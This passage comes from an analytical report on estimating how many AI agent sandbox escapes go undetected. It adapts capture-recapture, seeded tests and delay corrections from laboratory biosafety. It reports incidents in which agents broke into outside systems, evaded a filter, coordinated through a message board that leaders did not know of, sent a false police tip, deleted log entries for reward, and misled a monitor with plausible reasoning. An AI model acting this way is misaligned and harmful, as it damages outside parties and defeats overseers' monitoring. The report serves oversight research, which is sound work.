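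Laboratories had detected all 11 incidents and reported them internally and then to an authority, so 2.1 is not a suitable multiplier for unnoticed failures. The incidents were missed only when somebody tried to count them. GAO found them in the programme's own database. The reporting form had no place to record that an incident involved failed inactivation, so officials could not easily search for such cases. AI developers will have the same difficulty counting escapes if their logs record "unexpected network activity" without saying whether the model reached an outsider.

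The audit also provides a small test of capture–recapture. NIH, which takes reports about genetically modified pathogens, first told the auditors that it knew of no such failures. The auditors then found four on NIH's forms. All four were among the 21, but only one, a 2012 failure to kill three species of *Brucella*, was among the programme's original ten. With lists of ten and four and one shared case, the simple formula gives an estimated total of 40 failures, and Chapman's gives 26.5.

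Chapman's figure is close to 21 partly by luck. The programme had initially named one of NIH's four cases, and one in four is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to 81%. After the audit, the programme's list had 21 cases, including all four on NIH's list. With those numbers, both formulas give exactly 21, as if every failure had been counted.

That can't be right either, because a laboratory that reports a failure to one agency is likely to report it to the other, so the full lists are far from independent, and neither contains failures that nobody noticed. Health department officials told GAO that some failures may stay undetected if nobody falls ill and nobody tests whether the microbe is still alive. None of the 21 made anyone ill. In one of them, an army site in Utah sent 575 shipments of live anthrax bacteria to 194 laboratories and contractors over 12 years. During the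 audit, GAO also learned of a failure with the tuberculosis bacterium that only the laboratory had known about, because no federal rule required a report.

### Why Anthropic's lists give exactly four

Anthropic's July list had three incidents, and its September list had those three plus one more. The simple formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, and Chapman's gives the same total, 4 × 5 ÷ 4 − 1 = 4. The lists already include four distinct incidents, so the estimates, taken at face value, imply that Anthropic has missed none.

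But the formulas would have given the same answer however many escapes there had been. When every case on the shorter list is also on the longer one, m equals a, and both formulas reduce to b, the length of the longer list. The usual standard error is also zero, which makes the estimate look certain. If there had been 20 serious incidents, and 16 had left no sign that either search could recognise, the estimate would still have been four.

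The two lists overlap completely because they are not independent. Both came from searches of the same company's transcripts for evidence that a model had reached the internet, and AI did much of the searching each time. The people who ran the final scan already knew about the four incidents, so it would have been obvious to them that a scan that missed those incidents had failed.

A useful second list has to come from people who don't rely on the developer's transcripts. In September, outside researchers began to find traces of OpenAI's agents on other people's websites. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a report based on data from the research firm Transluce. According to the report, the agents accessed a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June and got around a filter that was blocking their requests. Researchers also said that OpenAI's agents had used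 at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web.

Even these lists are not fully independent of the developer's, because thousands of requests to one site are easy to spot from both ends. Also, once outsiders publish a case, the developer will look for it and probably find it, which will make the overlap too large. Both sides should therefore finalize their lists before either sees the other's.

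If the two lists have no sites in common, Chapman's formula still gives an estimate, but a very rough one. For example, if the developer lists three affected sites and outsiders list ten others, the estimate is 43, with a margin of error of about 50 either way. An analyst could conclude little more than that the true number may well be several times the 13 already seen.

Comparing lists is useful even without a formula. Parekh and The Next Web both mention a Meta model that broke into another company's systems, which Parekh dates to August. This incident isn't among the nine counted earlier, so the published total for the period is at least ten.

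### Planted cases

Outside bodies check clinical laboratories by sending them samples whose contents only the sender knows. A developer can check its searches in much the same way, by planting artificial escapes among its transcripts:

estimated total = real cases found ÷ share of planted cases found.

If a search finds 40 of 50 planted cases, its sensitivity is about 80%. If it also finds four real cases, the estimated total is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5, so the search has probably missed one. Because there were only 50 planted cases, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 66% to 90%, which gives a total between 4.4 and 6.

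Chance adds more uncertainty, even if the sensitivity is exactly 80%. If every total had seemed equally likely beforehand, there would be about a one in three chance that the search missed nothing and a one in seven chance that it missed three or more.

The result depends on where the developer plants the cases. In a two-stage scan like Anthropic's, the first stage might pass on 45 of the 50 and the second might flag 40 of those. A developer that planted cases only among the transcripts reaching the second stage would measure a sensitivity of 89% and miss the loss at the first stage. Planting cases at either stage would not have revealed the set of transcripts that Anthropic's July search overlooked. To test for that kind of gap, a developer has to carry out the artificial escape in the test environment itself, against a harmless target that it owns, and check whether the transcript reaches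 a reviewer.

Planted cases also have to resemble the escapes that searches miss, and nobody knows what those look like. Copies of known incidents are easy to make, but they resemble escapes that somebody has already found, so a sensitivity measured with them is likely to be too high. It helps if people outside the search team write a wide variety of cases and reviewers don't know which ones are artificial.

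Anthropic has published the results of something close to a small seeded test, in which it ran the transcripts of its first three incidents past several of its monitors. New monitors built to detect sandbox escapes caught the behaviour reliably. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have flagged two of the three. With so few cases, that result is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 9% to 99%, and this monitor may not have been the reviewer in the final scan. The result is still a reason not to assume a sensitivity of 100%. Investigations by METR and Anthropic both found that records can be incomplete or inaccurate and that automated reviewers can be misled.

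The final scan was also a kind of seeded test, because it had four known incidents to find and found them all. If the four were independent, this result would imply a sensitivity of at least 47%, with 95% confidence, and therefore at most eight serious incidents in total. But all four came from one partner's tests and involved the same kind of misconfiguration. If they count as only one planted case, the sensitivity could be as low as 5% and the total as high as 80. Nothing suggests that the total is near 80, but finding four similar cases doesn't rule it out.

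### Samples with no finds

Planted cases measure how well a search finds the kinds of escapes that somebody thought to plant. To look for other kinds, a developer can have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag. Laboratories do something similar when they try to grow a microbe from material that should be dead.

Most such samples will contain no escapes, and the question is then how many there could still be. If a share r of the unflagged transcripts contain an escape, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest share still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large samples it is close to

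upper limit = 3 ÷ n.

Suppose people read 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage of Anthropic's scan did not pass on, and find no escapes. The upper limit on the share of transcripts with escapes is then 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, which is about 470,000 of the 472 million. There is no reason to think the true number is close to this limit. But a reader who hears that experts checked 3,000 transcripts and found no escapes will probably assume that the sample ruled out much more than it did.

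The upper limit falls slowly as the sample grows. To bring it down to 100 transcripts, people would have to read about 14 million, and a single run can last more than a day. AI reviewers could read that many, but they miss some escapes. If a reviewer recognises 80% of escapes, the upper limit for a sample of 3,000 transcripts rises from 470,000 to about 590,000.

Sampling where escapes are likely is more efficient. The 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage all showed signs of internet access, and Claude dismissed nearly all of them. Reading 3,000 of the dismissed transcripts and finding no escapes would give a limit of about 9,200 transcripts, which is 51 times lower for the same work. These limits are on the number of transcripts rather than incidents, and one incident can include hundreds of transcripts, as the Hugging Face attack did.

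Sampling environments instead of transcripts would be better still, because one faulty environment can produce many escapes. Suppose a developer has 3,000 test environments and checks the network connections of 300 chosen at random. If all 300 are sealed as intended, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 28 of the 3,000 are faulty. It could then check the other 2,700, which would be far less work than reading hundreds of millions of transcripts. Checking connections would still miss cases like AISI's, but the developer should have a list of the tests that allow internet access and can search those separately.

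The same calculation could estimate how many of the tens of thousands of episodes in Axios's report were external escapes, which the total alone doesn't show. If there are 30,000 episodes and an independent reader checks a random 300, finding no external escapes would put the number at no more than about 300. Finding three would suggest about 300, with a range from roughly 60 to 870.

### Detection probabilities for the calculation

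No developer has published a proper seeded test or a random sample of unflagged transcripts, so choosing a value for p₁ still takes a good deal of judgement. The choice depends most on whether the developer has searched its old transcripts.

For a developer that hasn't searched its old transcripts, the best evidence comes from the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents. Someone noticed the Hugging Face attack without such a search, but nobody noticed the other four that way, so the detection probability is about one in five. Five cases are compatible with a probability anywhere from under 1% to 72%, and escapes that are still undiscovered would lower the estimate. A range of 5% to 50% seems reasonable for serious escapes. If such a developer noticed one serious escape without a search, that would imply between 2 and 20 in total.

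A developer that has searched as widely as Anthropic should have a much higher probability of detecting serious escapes, perhaps 0.5 to 0.95. The lower end allows for escapes that the search wasn't designed to find. Anthropic's four incidents would then imply a total of four to eight. No published evidence shows that even a wide search finds most minor escapes, so for those it is safer to use the range for developers that haven't searched.

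## Allowing for the delay before discovery

People keep finding old escapes, so the detection probability p₁ is lower for last month's escapes than for last year's. An analyst who uses one value for both will make the latest months look safer than they were.

Before an event appears in a published count, it has to be discovered, then reported to someone outside the organisation, then published, and each step can add a delay. The first delay depends mostly on monitoring, the second on staff and managers, and the third on whoever decides what to publish. A single figure for the delay may not show which of the three is long.

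### Delays in laboratory cases

The three tularaemia infections in Klotz's data happened at Boston University in 2004. Two researchers fell ill in May and a third in September, but nobody recognised the disease until the autumn. The university told health authorities in November, and the public learned of the infections in January 2005. The first two infections took about five months to discover and another two to become public. An analyst counting from public sources at the end of 2004 would have found none of the three, although the authorities already had them on file.

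The delay was much shorter in Beijing in 2004. A student who had worked at the national virology institute fell ill with SARS on 25 March. Doctors suspected SARS only after a nurse who had cared for her also fell ill, and the health ministry announced a suspected case on 22 April. The three delays together lasted four weeks, and most of that time passed before discovery. By then the student's mother had caught the disease and died, and the outbreak eventually grew to nine cases.

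From 24 July to 20 August 2019, an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, north-west China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria in its exhaust. The release was discovered three to four months later, in late November, when students at a nearby veterinary institute tested positive. Officials made the outbreak public in December, but the city did not publish a count of 3,245 infections until September 2020, so the size of an event can take much longer to establish than the fact that it happened.

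In Beijing and Lanzhou, nobody found the failure until people outside the facility responsible fell ill or tested positive. A release that infects nobody can stay hidden for much longer. The live anthrax shipments in GAO's audit went on for 12 years, so the earliest went undiscovered for about that long.

Routine data would be a better guide than famous cases. The Public Health Agency of Canada collects exposure reports from licensed laboratories and analyses them every year, including the time from incident to report. That interval combines the first two delays. For needle injuries and splashes, which people notice at once, nearly all of it is reporting time. The interval is a poor guide to how long infections go unnoticed, because an infection that nobody has discovered has no report.

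### Delays in the AI cases

The 2026 disclosures give enough dates for a similar comparison.

| Event | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Published | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 7–8 months |
| Earliest of the incidents Anthropic found in July | April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 3–4 months |
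| OpenAI agent uses a stranger's Hugging Face credential | 13 May | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | By 26 August | Up to 105 days |
| OpenAI agents create a Hugging Face repository | 26 May | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | By 26 August | Up to 92 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | After mid-September | 7 October | 9 October | 83 days |

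Where the dates are known, discovery took up most of the time between an incident and its disclosure. Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to find its April incident, then three days to contact the companies involved and another three to publish. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company chose the search method that missed the January incident because it wanted to disclose quickly and had so many transcripts to search.

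The police tip took longest to find relative to how easy it was to see. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip while inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. The police had the tip in their records the whole time, but it was marked as spam and never forwarded to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's call to the police to 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

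The date of discovery is less certain. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic found the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic found it after publishing the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts. In that case, either the scan did not include that transcript or nobody who saw it thought it serious enough to follow up.

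The publication delays in the table may also look short because the table includes only cases that became public. If a developer found an escape in June and still hasn't published it, the case can't appear there. Minor cases may have to wait for a scheduled document. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months. A finding made at a random point between risk reports waits one and a half to three months on average, even if nobody holds it back. Anthropic has now started publishing separate reports more often, which should shorten the wait.

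### The warnings OpenAI missed

The ten days in the table for the Hugging Face attack do not include the longer period before it, when OpenAI had signs of trouble on at least three occasions.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and also saw cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported this advice.

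The third warning came on 5 July, after the agents' activity brought down the internal server. This time responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the software flaw to the server's maker. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems.

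OpenAI then learned of the attack when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but did not know who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July agents attacking OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's, set off a new alert, and responders began stopping the runs within six hours. They connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the company confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

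The three early warnings came before the Hugging Face attack and were, by the definition used here, signs of internal escapes and near misses. They matter for estimation because people at OpenAI had noticed each of them, but the information had not reached everyone who needed it. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant, about six weeks after another team had seen it. In the formula, that is a loss at p₂, internal reporting, rather than at p₁. Dating discovery to the first sighting gives a delay of days for the May activity, while dating it to when the responsible people understood the activity gives about two months. The second date is better for a count because nobody could have added the case to an incident log before then.

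Almost all of these dates come from OpenAI. It limited the outside investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the late May sighting and the 19 July alert. METR says that OpenAI's own investigation process was also out of scope. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company that let the models escape also decided what the investigators could see. They quote one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on its last visit, when it got much fuller data. That visit was in mid-August, a month after the attack. As in Lanzhou, learning the size of the event took longer than learning that it had happened.

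### Correcting the count

Insurers have to estimate claims for accidents that have happened but that nobody has yet reported, and epidemiologists do the same for recent cases of a disease. The method is to group events by when they happened, not when they became public, and then divide:

estimated events in a period = known events from that period ÷ share of its events that should be known by now.

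The share comes from the distribution of delays. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, in which an undiscovered event has the same chance of discovery every month, however old it is. If the median delay is m months, the chance that an event is known a months after it happened is

F(a) = 1 − 2^(−a/m).

Suppose the median delay before discovery is three months. An event on the first day of the last month has about a 21% chance of being discovered by the end of the month, and an event on the last day has almost no chance. The average over the month is about 11%, so each known case represents about nine events.

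The same calculation for earlier months gives the following shares. The third column assumes that ten escapes really happened in every month.

| When the events happened | Share known by now | Known cases | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 11% | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| 1–2 months ago | 29% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 2–3 months ago | 44% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 3–4 months ago | 55% | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 4–5 months ago | 65% | 6.5 | 1.5 |
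| 5–6 months ago | 72% | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Known cases seem to fall from seven a month to one, although the actual rate has not changed. A developer that introduced a safety measure four months ago could easily credit it with the drop.

The multiplier of nine is correct on average but of little use for a single month. If one case from the last month is known, the true number could be anything from one to about 50. If none is known, the formula gives zero, but there could have been up to about 28. It is usually better to leave out the last month or two and estimate the rate from older months, whose multipliers are smaller.

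The result also depends heavily on the median delay. For six months of events taken together, the multiplier is 1.3 with a median delay of one month, 2.2 with three months, and 6.5 with a year.

The formula assumes that someone eventually finds every event. If searches will eventually find only 80% of escapes, F must be multiplied by 0.8, and one case from the last month then represents about 12 events. But the ranges given for p₁ describe what developers had found by September 2026, so they already include the effect of delay up to that point. Applying the delay correction to the same incidents would count that effect twice. The correction applies to events that happened after the evidence for p₁ was collected, such as escapes in the autumn of 2026.

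### Why observed delays run short

Four of the cases in the AI table have at least a rough discovery date, with delays of about nine days, two to three months, three to four months and seven months. Their median is close to three months, which is almost certainly too low an estimate of the true median delay because it leaves out events that nobody has discovered yet.

In the invented example, about 28 of the 60 escapes in six months are known. The true median delay is three months, but the median among the 28 is only about 1.3 months, because recent escapes that take longer to discover aren't known yet. Using 1.3 months in the formula would give an estimate of about 37 escapes instead of 60.

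Statisticians call this right truncation, and they correct for it by taking into account the longest delay each case could have had. An escape from May can be in a count made at the end of July only if someone found it within about three months. So instead of asking how likely a delay of d is, the analyst asks how likely it is given that it had to be shorter than the event's age:

likelihood of one case = f(d) ÷ F(a),

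where f is the probability density of the delay, a is the event's age at the time of the count, and F(a) is the chance of discovery by that age. The best estimate of the median is the one that makes the product of these terms over all known cases as large as possible.

This works well with hundreds of cases, but with only four, many different medians fit about equally well. The method also can't reveal delays longer than the period it covers. Anthropic began running cyber tests in February 2025, so by August 2026 it could not have observed a delay longer than about 18 months, however common such delays turn out to be. The anthrax shipments show the risk of using the exponential curve to fill that gap. With a three-month median, the chance of a 12-year delay would be about one in 280 trillion. Real delays probably come from a mixture of events that people find quickly and events that they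 find only through a special search.

### Discoveries that come together

A more serious problem with the 2026 cases is that the correction assumes the chance of discovery depends on how long ago an event happened. For Anthropic's incidents, it depended on the calendar date, because OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the search. Anthropic and AISI had both published by 4 August, so after months without a public case, there were three disclosures in 15 days.

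The delay for the April incident is therefore mostly the time from April to late July. If OpenAI had made its disclosure in May and Anthropic had reacted in the same way, the delay would have been about a month, even though the incident would have been the same and just as hard to find. A curve fitted to such delays mainly reflects when the incidents happened relative to one search, so it is very little help in predicting how long the next escape will stay hidden.

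The correction can be badly wrong, as an invented example shows. A developer has no routine monitoring but searches all its transcripts at the end of June and the end of December, and each search finds 80% of the escapes since the last one. Delays are spread evenly between zero and six months, with a median of three months, as in the earlier example. But at the end of May the developer knows of no escapes from that month, while at the end of June, after the search, it knows of 80% of June's. Each known case from June therefore represents 1.25 escapes, but the exponential formula would count it as nine.

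An analyst should therefore ask each developer when it last searched, which transcripts it covered, and how it has monitored its tests since. The count of events before the search needs a correction for those the search missed, while the count of later events needs a delay correction based on current monitoring. For Anthropic, the dividing line between these periods is the summer of 2026, when it added a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt and alerts a person as it happens. The delay should fall from months to minutes for escapes that this monitor recognises, but the others will stay undiscovered until somebody searches again, which another company's disclosure may once more prompt.

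## Combining the evidence and testing the comparison with laboratories

This section puts a range for each stage into the multiplier formula. To simplify the arithmetic, it combines the last two stages into one outside reporting probability, p₃ × p₄, which is the chance that an escape reported inside an organisation becomes public.

| Stage | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Internal reporting | 0.5 | 0.95 |
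| Outside reporting | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.045 | 0.456 |
| Multiplier (1 ÷ product) | 22 | 2.2 |

The multiplier is between about 2 and 22, so ten published escapes would mean a total of between 22 and 222. These ranges are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the three probabilities in AI testing. They would suit a mixed group of developers, some of which have searched their old transcripts.

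### From extremes to a simulation

Both ends of that range are unlikely, because all three stages would have to be at their best or worst together. Epidemiologists have a standard way to handle this. *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* starts from 43,677 confirmed cases of swine flu and corrects for whether the patient sought care, whether someone took a specimen, whether it went for confirmation, whether the laboratory detected the virus, and whether anyone reported the result. It uses a range for each of these five steps instead of a single value. In *Estimates of the True Number of Cases of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2010) used the same kind of model for Beijing and estimated 1.46 to 2.30 million infections from 10,844 confirmed cases, a multiplier of 135 to 212.

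In the simulation, a computer picks a random value for each probability, calculates the multiplier, and repeats this thousands of times. *Estimating dengue under-reporting in Puerto Rico using a multiplier model* uses 10,000 repetitions, and *Estimated Burden of Coccidioidomycosis*, on a fungal lung disease, uses 100,000. The range to report is the middle 95% of the results.

The analyst has to choose a distribution for each input. Mengesha and colleagues use the log-normal, which needs only a best guess and a factor u, chosen so that the analyst is 95% sure the true value lies between the guess divided by u and the guess multiplied by u. They also exclude values below the number of known cases. The log-normal works well for totals, but it can produce probabilities above 1, so a distribution with fixed limits is safer for the probabilities of the separate stages.

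If the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.3 to 0.4 is as likely as 0.6 to 0.8, the illustrative ranges give a median multiplier of 7 and a 95% range of 3.3 to 15. An even spread on the ordinary scale lowers the median to about 6, so the choice of scale makes little difference here.

Detection contributes most to the width of the multiplier's range, accounting for about 52% of the variance in the multiplier's logarithm, compared with 26% for outside reporting and 22% for internal reporting. The highest possible multiplier is ten times the lowest. Knowing the exact value for detection would cut that ratio to 3.8, while knowing the exact value for internal reporting would cut it only to 5.3. If an analyst can fund only one study, a seeded test would therefore be more useful than a staff survey.

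The simulated range is narrower than the extremes only because a low value at one stage is usually combined with a higher one at another. That may not happen in practice, since a developer that monitors its tests badly may also have a poor reporting culture. If the three probabilities always rise and fall together, the 95% range widens to between 2.3 and 21, nearly the full range between the extremes.

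Chance also matters much more for escapes than for flu, because there are so few escapes. Even if we knew that the multiplier was exactly 7, and every total had seemed equally likely beforehand, six published cases would be compatible with anything from about 20 to 90 escapes.

### Different multipliers for different escapes

Using one multiplier for all developers hides large differences between them. The next table uses the detection and internal reporting ranges from the earlier sections, and keeps the outside reporting range at 0.3 to 0.6.

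| Kind of escape | Detection | Internal reporting | Extremes of the multiplier | Simulated 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, at a developer that has searched its old transcripts | 0.5–0.95 | 1 | 1.8–6.7 | 2.0–5.7 |
| Serious, at a developer that has not | 0.05–0.5 | 0.6–0.95 | 3.5–111 | 5.7–69 |
| Minor | 0.05–0.5 | 0.05–0.65 | 5–1,333 | 12–570 |

The probability of outside reporting has the least evidence behind it. Its range is probably too high for minor escapes, and too low for serious ones at a company that looks for incidents intending to publish them. If Anthropic published every serious incident it found, its probability of outside reporting is 1 and its multiplier is between about 1 and 2.

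Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude. For minor escapes, the top of the range is 260 times the bottom. The simulation reduces this ratio to about 47, which would be within their limit, but only if the stages are independent. It seems better not to publish a number for minor escapes yet.

Missing cases also weaken conclusions drawn from the published ones. Six of the nine incidents counted earlier were serious, or 67%. If another nine went unpublished, the true share of serious incidents could be anywhere from 33% to 83%, depending on how many of those nine were serious. With a multiplier of 7, the range would be 10% to 95%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds of this kind, which the economist Charles Manski developed, for results from incident databases.

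### Correcting for each loss once

Borrowed ratios make it easy to count the same loss twice. The Belgian multiplier of 17 to 47, for example, already includes failures of internal reporting. Dividing this by a detection probability of 0.3 to 0.8 gives 21 to 157 events for each one in an authority's files. Dividing again by an internal reporting probability of 0.5 would wrongly raise the upper figure to 313.

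A less obvious error arises when a developer finds escapes in two ways. People whose job is to search transcripts nearly always report what they find, so the internal reporting probability should apply only to escapes that staff came across by other means:

share known inside = s + (1 − s) × r × p₂

Here s is the chance that the search finds an escape, and r is the chance that someone notices an escape that the search misses. With s at 0.6, r at 0.2 and p₂ at 0.65, the organisation knows of 65% of its escapes. With the same numbers, the single-chain formula gives a detection probability of 0.68, which is multiplied by 0.65 to give a known share of only 44%. The estimated total would then be about 1.5 times too high.

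### Published estimates

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many AI escapes go uncounted. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, describes its record as always a fraction of what really happens, but does not estimate that fraction.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) is the closest work in method. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while shutting down and restarting the software that carried their logs. On average, about 7% of a run's actions reached no log. Theodoro used capture–recapture to estimate the total number of actions from two activity logs and a record of the state in which the agents left the system. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding another 23 set aside for technical faults such as late calls.

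Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because both activity logs had failed in the same outage. In separate simulations, when the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show, the intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time. They were barely wider than before, so an analyst looking at the result would have had no warning.

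Theodoro counts actions rather than escapes, so the 7% can't be used as a detection probability. The experiments still support checking a developer's transcripts against a different kind of record, such as the logs of the systems an agent reached.

The closest thing to an actual AI undercount is a case study by Mengesha and colleagues on conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For the United States in 2024, they found two cases in the AI Incident Database and estimated a true total of about 2.4 million. For 2025, the database entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, against an estimate of 4 million. The implied multiplier fell from 1.2 million to between 36 and 400 in a year, mostly because two entries in 2025 each summarised a large number of cases. A single report covering many escapes would distort an escape multiplier in the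 same way.

### Which laboratory figures carry over

A laboratory ratio is useful for AI only if the cause of the loss exists in AI testing too.

| Laboratory figure | Likely cause of the loss | Does the cause exist in AI testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Only one infection in five or six followed a known accident | Nobody saw the accident, and no record of it existed | Mostly not, because a transcript normally records the event |
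| Belgian staff reported about 65% of incidents | They thought the others were too minor | Yes |
| Belgian staff named at least 2.6 times as many infections as safety officers did | News did not reach the safety office | Yes, as with the message board at OpenAI |
| A third of known infections reached the scientific literature | Routine cases did not merit an article | No, because developers publish on their own websites |
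| Belgium's labour ministry received no reports | Most officers had not heard of the duty to report | Probably not, because the AI laws on frontier models apply to a few large companies with lawyers |

The laboratory figures on staff behaviour apply to AI better than the other figures do. A technician who has a small spill and an engineer who sees an odd network log must both decide whether to report it, and both may misjudge how serious it is.

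The publication figure of one third is the laboratory figure least applicable to AI, even though it falls within the illustrative range for outside reporting, because AI companies have other reasons for not publishing. An essay from the AI Incident Database argues that companies are among the best placed to catalogue AI incidents but avoid doing so because documenting a harm is close to documenting grounds for a lawsuit. Laboratories worry about liability too, but a laboratory infection usually harms an employee, while an external escape harms another organisation, which may be more willing to sue. Liability could therefore reduce publication more in AI, but we can't estimate how much more from laboratory data.

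Reporting ratios vary even within one field. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites studies of road injuries in which about two-thirds of cases in Queensland had no matching police record, while French police counts needed multiplying by 3.4. The French figure would need checking before anyone applied it to Queensland, and reporting differs much more between AI tests and laboratories than between those two places.

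Serious cases tend to be better reported, and this pattern is more dependable than any single ratio. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that existing records include 62% to 81% of deaths but only 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, because incidents with many deaths are more likely to be recorded.

### Why AI losses could be smaller

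Transcripts can last for years, so an AI developer can search them again whenever it learns of a new kind of escape. A laboratory spill leaves nothing to inspect once someone has wiped it up, and re-examining thousands of workers would cost much more than another transcript search.

A developer can also repeat an AI run, unlike a laboratory accident. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts of its incidents. Its internal research model had stopped its attack in the original run but continued in most of the repeats, so the original outcome may have been lucky. In a simulated copy of a faulty test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

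Such rates allow an estimate that doesn't start from published cases:

expected escapes = runs with an open connection × share of repeated runs in which the model attacks.

If a developer finds that 50 old runs of a similar test had an open connection but has lost the transcripts, an attack rate of 30% suggests about 15 escapes. That rate may be wrong for real conditions, because the newer models took harmful actions in the simulated copy only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

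### Why they could be larger

People with a laboratory infection often fall ill and see a doctor, but an organisation may not notice that an agent has copied its data, as happened with two of the companies in Anthropic's incidents. Victims will therefore reveal a smaller share of AI cases than of laboratory infections, although a victim that does notice can publish the case itself, as Hugging Face did.

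Testing is also growing. Sources told Mills that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If staff read the same number of transcripts each month while the number of runs doubles, the share they read halves. Automated monitors can keep up with the volume, but they also change, so a detection probability measured in July may be wrong by December. Insurers have a similar problem. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, and they expect models built on past losses to lag behind.

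Some records are outside the developer's control. Anthropic's first three incidents followed a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access, and Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. When an outside firm runs tests for several developers, a search by one developer will miss records held only by the firm or by another client. The estimate therefore needs a separate detection probability for each organisation that holds records.

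Unlike microbes, agents can also interfere with the evidence. Theodoro cites experiments in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and also unasked when doing so raised their reward. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and some deception. These cases were all discovered, so the share involving deception could be higher among undiscovered cases.

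Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own incidents. But one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. An agent can therefore mislead a reviewer without altering any record, so the seeded tests described earlier should include transcripts in which the model gives a plausible but wrong explanation.

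Given these differences, AI developers that search thoroughly probably detect failures better than laboratories do, and those that don't probably detect them worse, so an average of the two groups would not be accurate for either.

### Escapes that arrive in clusters

Shared faults make any multiplier less reliable. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's tests, and a fault in a widely used model could similarly cause incidents at many companies. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of AI deployments, and warn insurers to expect many losses at once.

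In the earlier example, with six published cases and a known multiplier of 7, the total is between about 20 and 90 if the cases came from six unrelated faults. If they came from two faults with three cases each, and people find or miss all the cases from a fault together, the range widens to between about 15 and 140. The simulation should therefore draw the faults first, and then the number of escapes each fault causes.

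Clustering can also help a search, because a developer that knows of one fault can check every other test for it. The remaining escapes are then more likely to come from faults that nobody has thought of, so the ease of finding the known cases is a poor guide to how easy the rest will be to find.

### The case for and against the comparison

Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, studied the American select agent programme, which licenses and inspects laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, as a model for regulating AI. They argue that in both fields governments have relatively little expertise, risks are hard to forecast and can arise during research as well as after release, and the technology changes quickly. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue for borrowing from epidemiology, because pathogens and AI systems both affect populations of unknown size and reporting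 is incomplete for both.

The important similarity for counting escapes is that accidents in both fields happen during research, and the organisation that caused the accident often holds most of the evidence and has reasons to keep it private. This supports using the same methods in both fields, but it provides little evidence about whether the ratios should be equal. Anderson-Samways and Acharya were not trying to estimate reporting rates, and they acknowledge that evidence from the programme doesn't support some of their lessons for AI. They also criticise the programme for relying on a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous. A transcript search that looks only for known kinds of escape has the same weakness.

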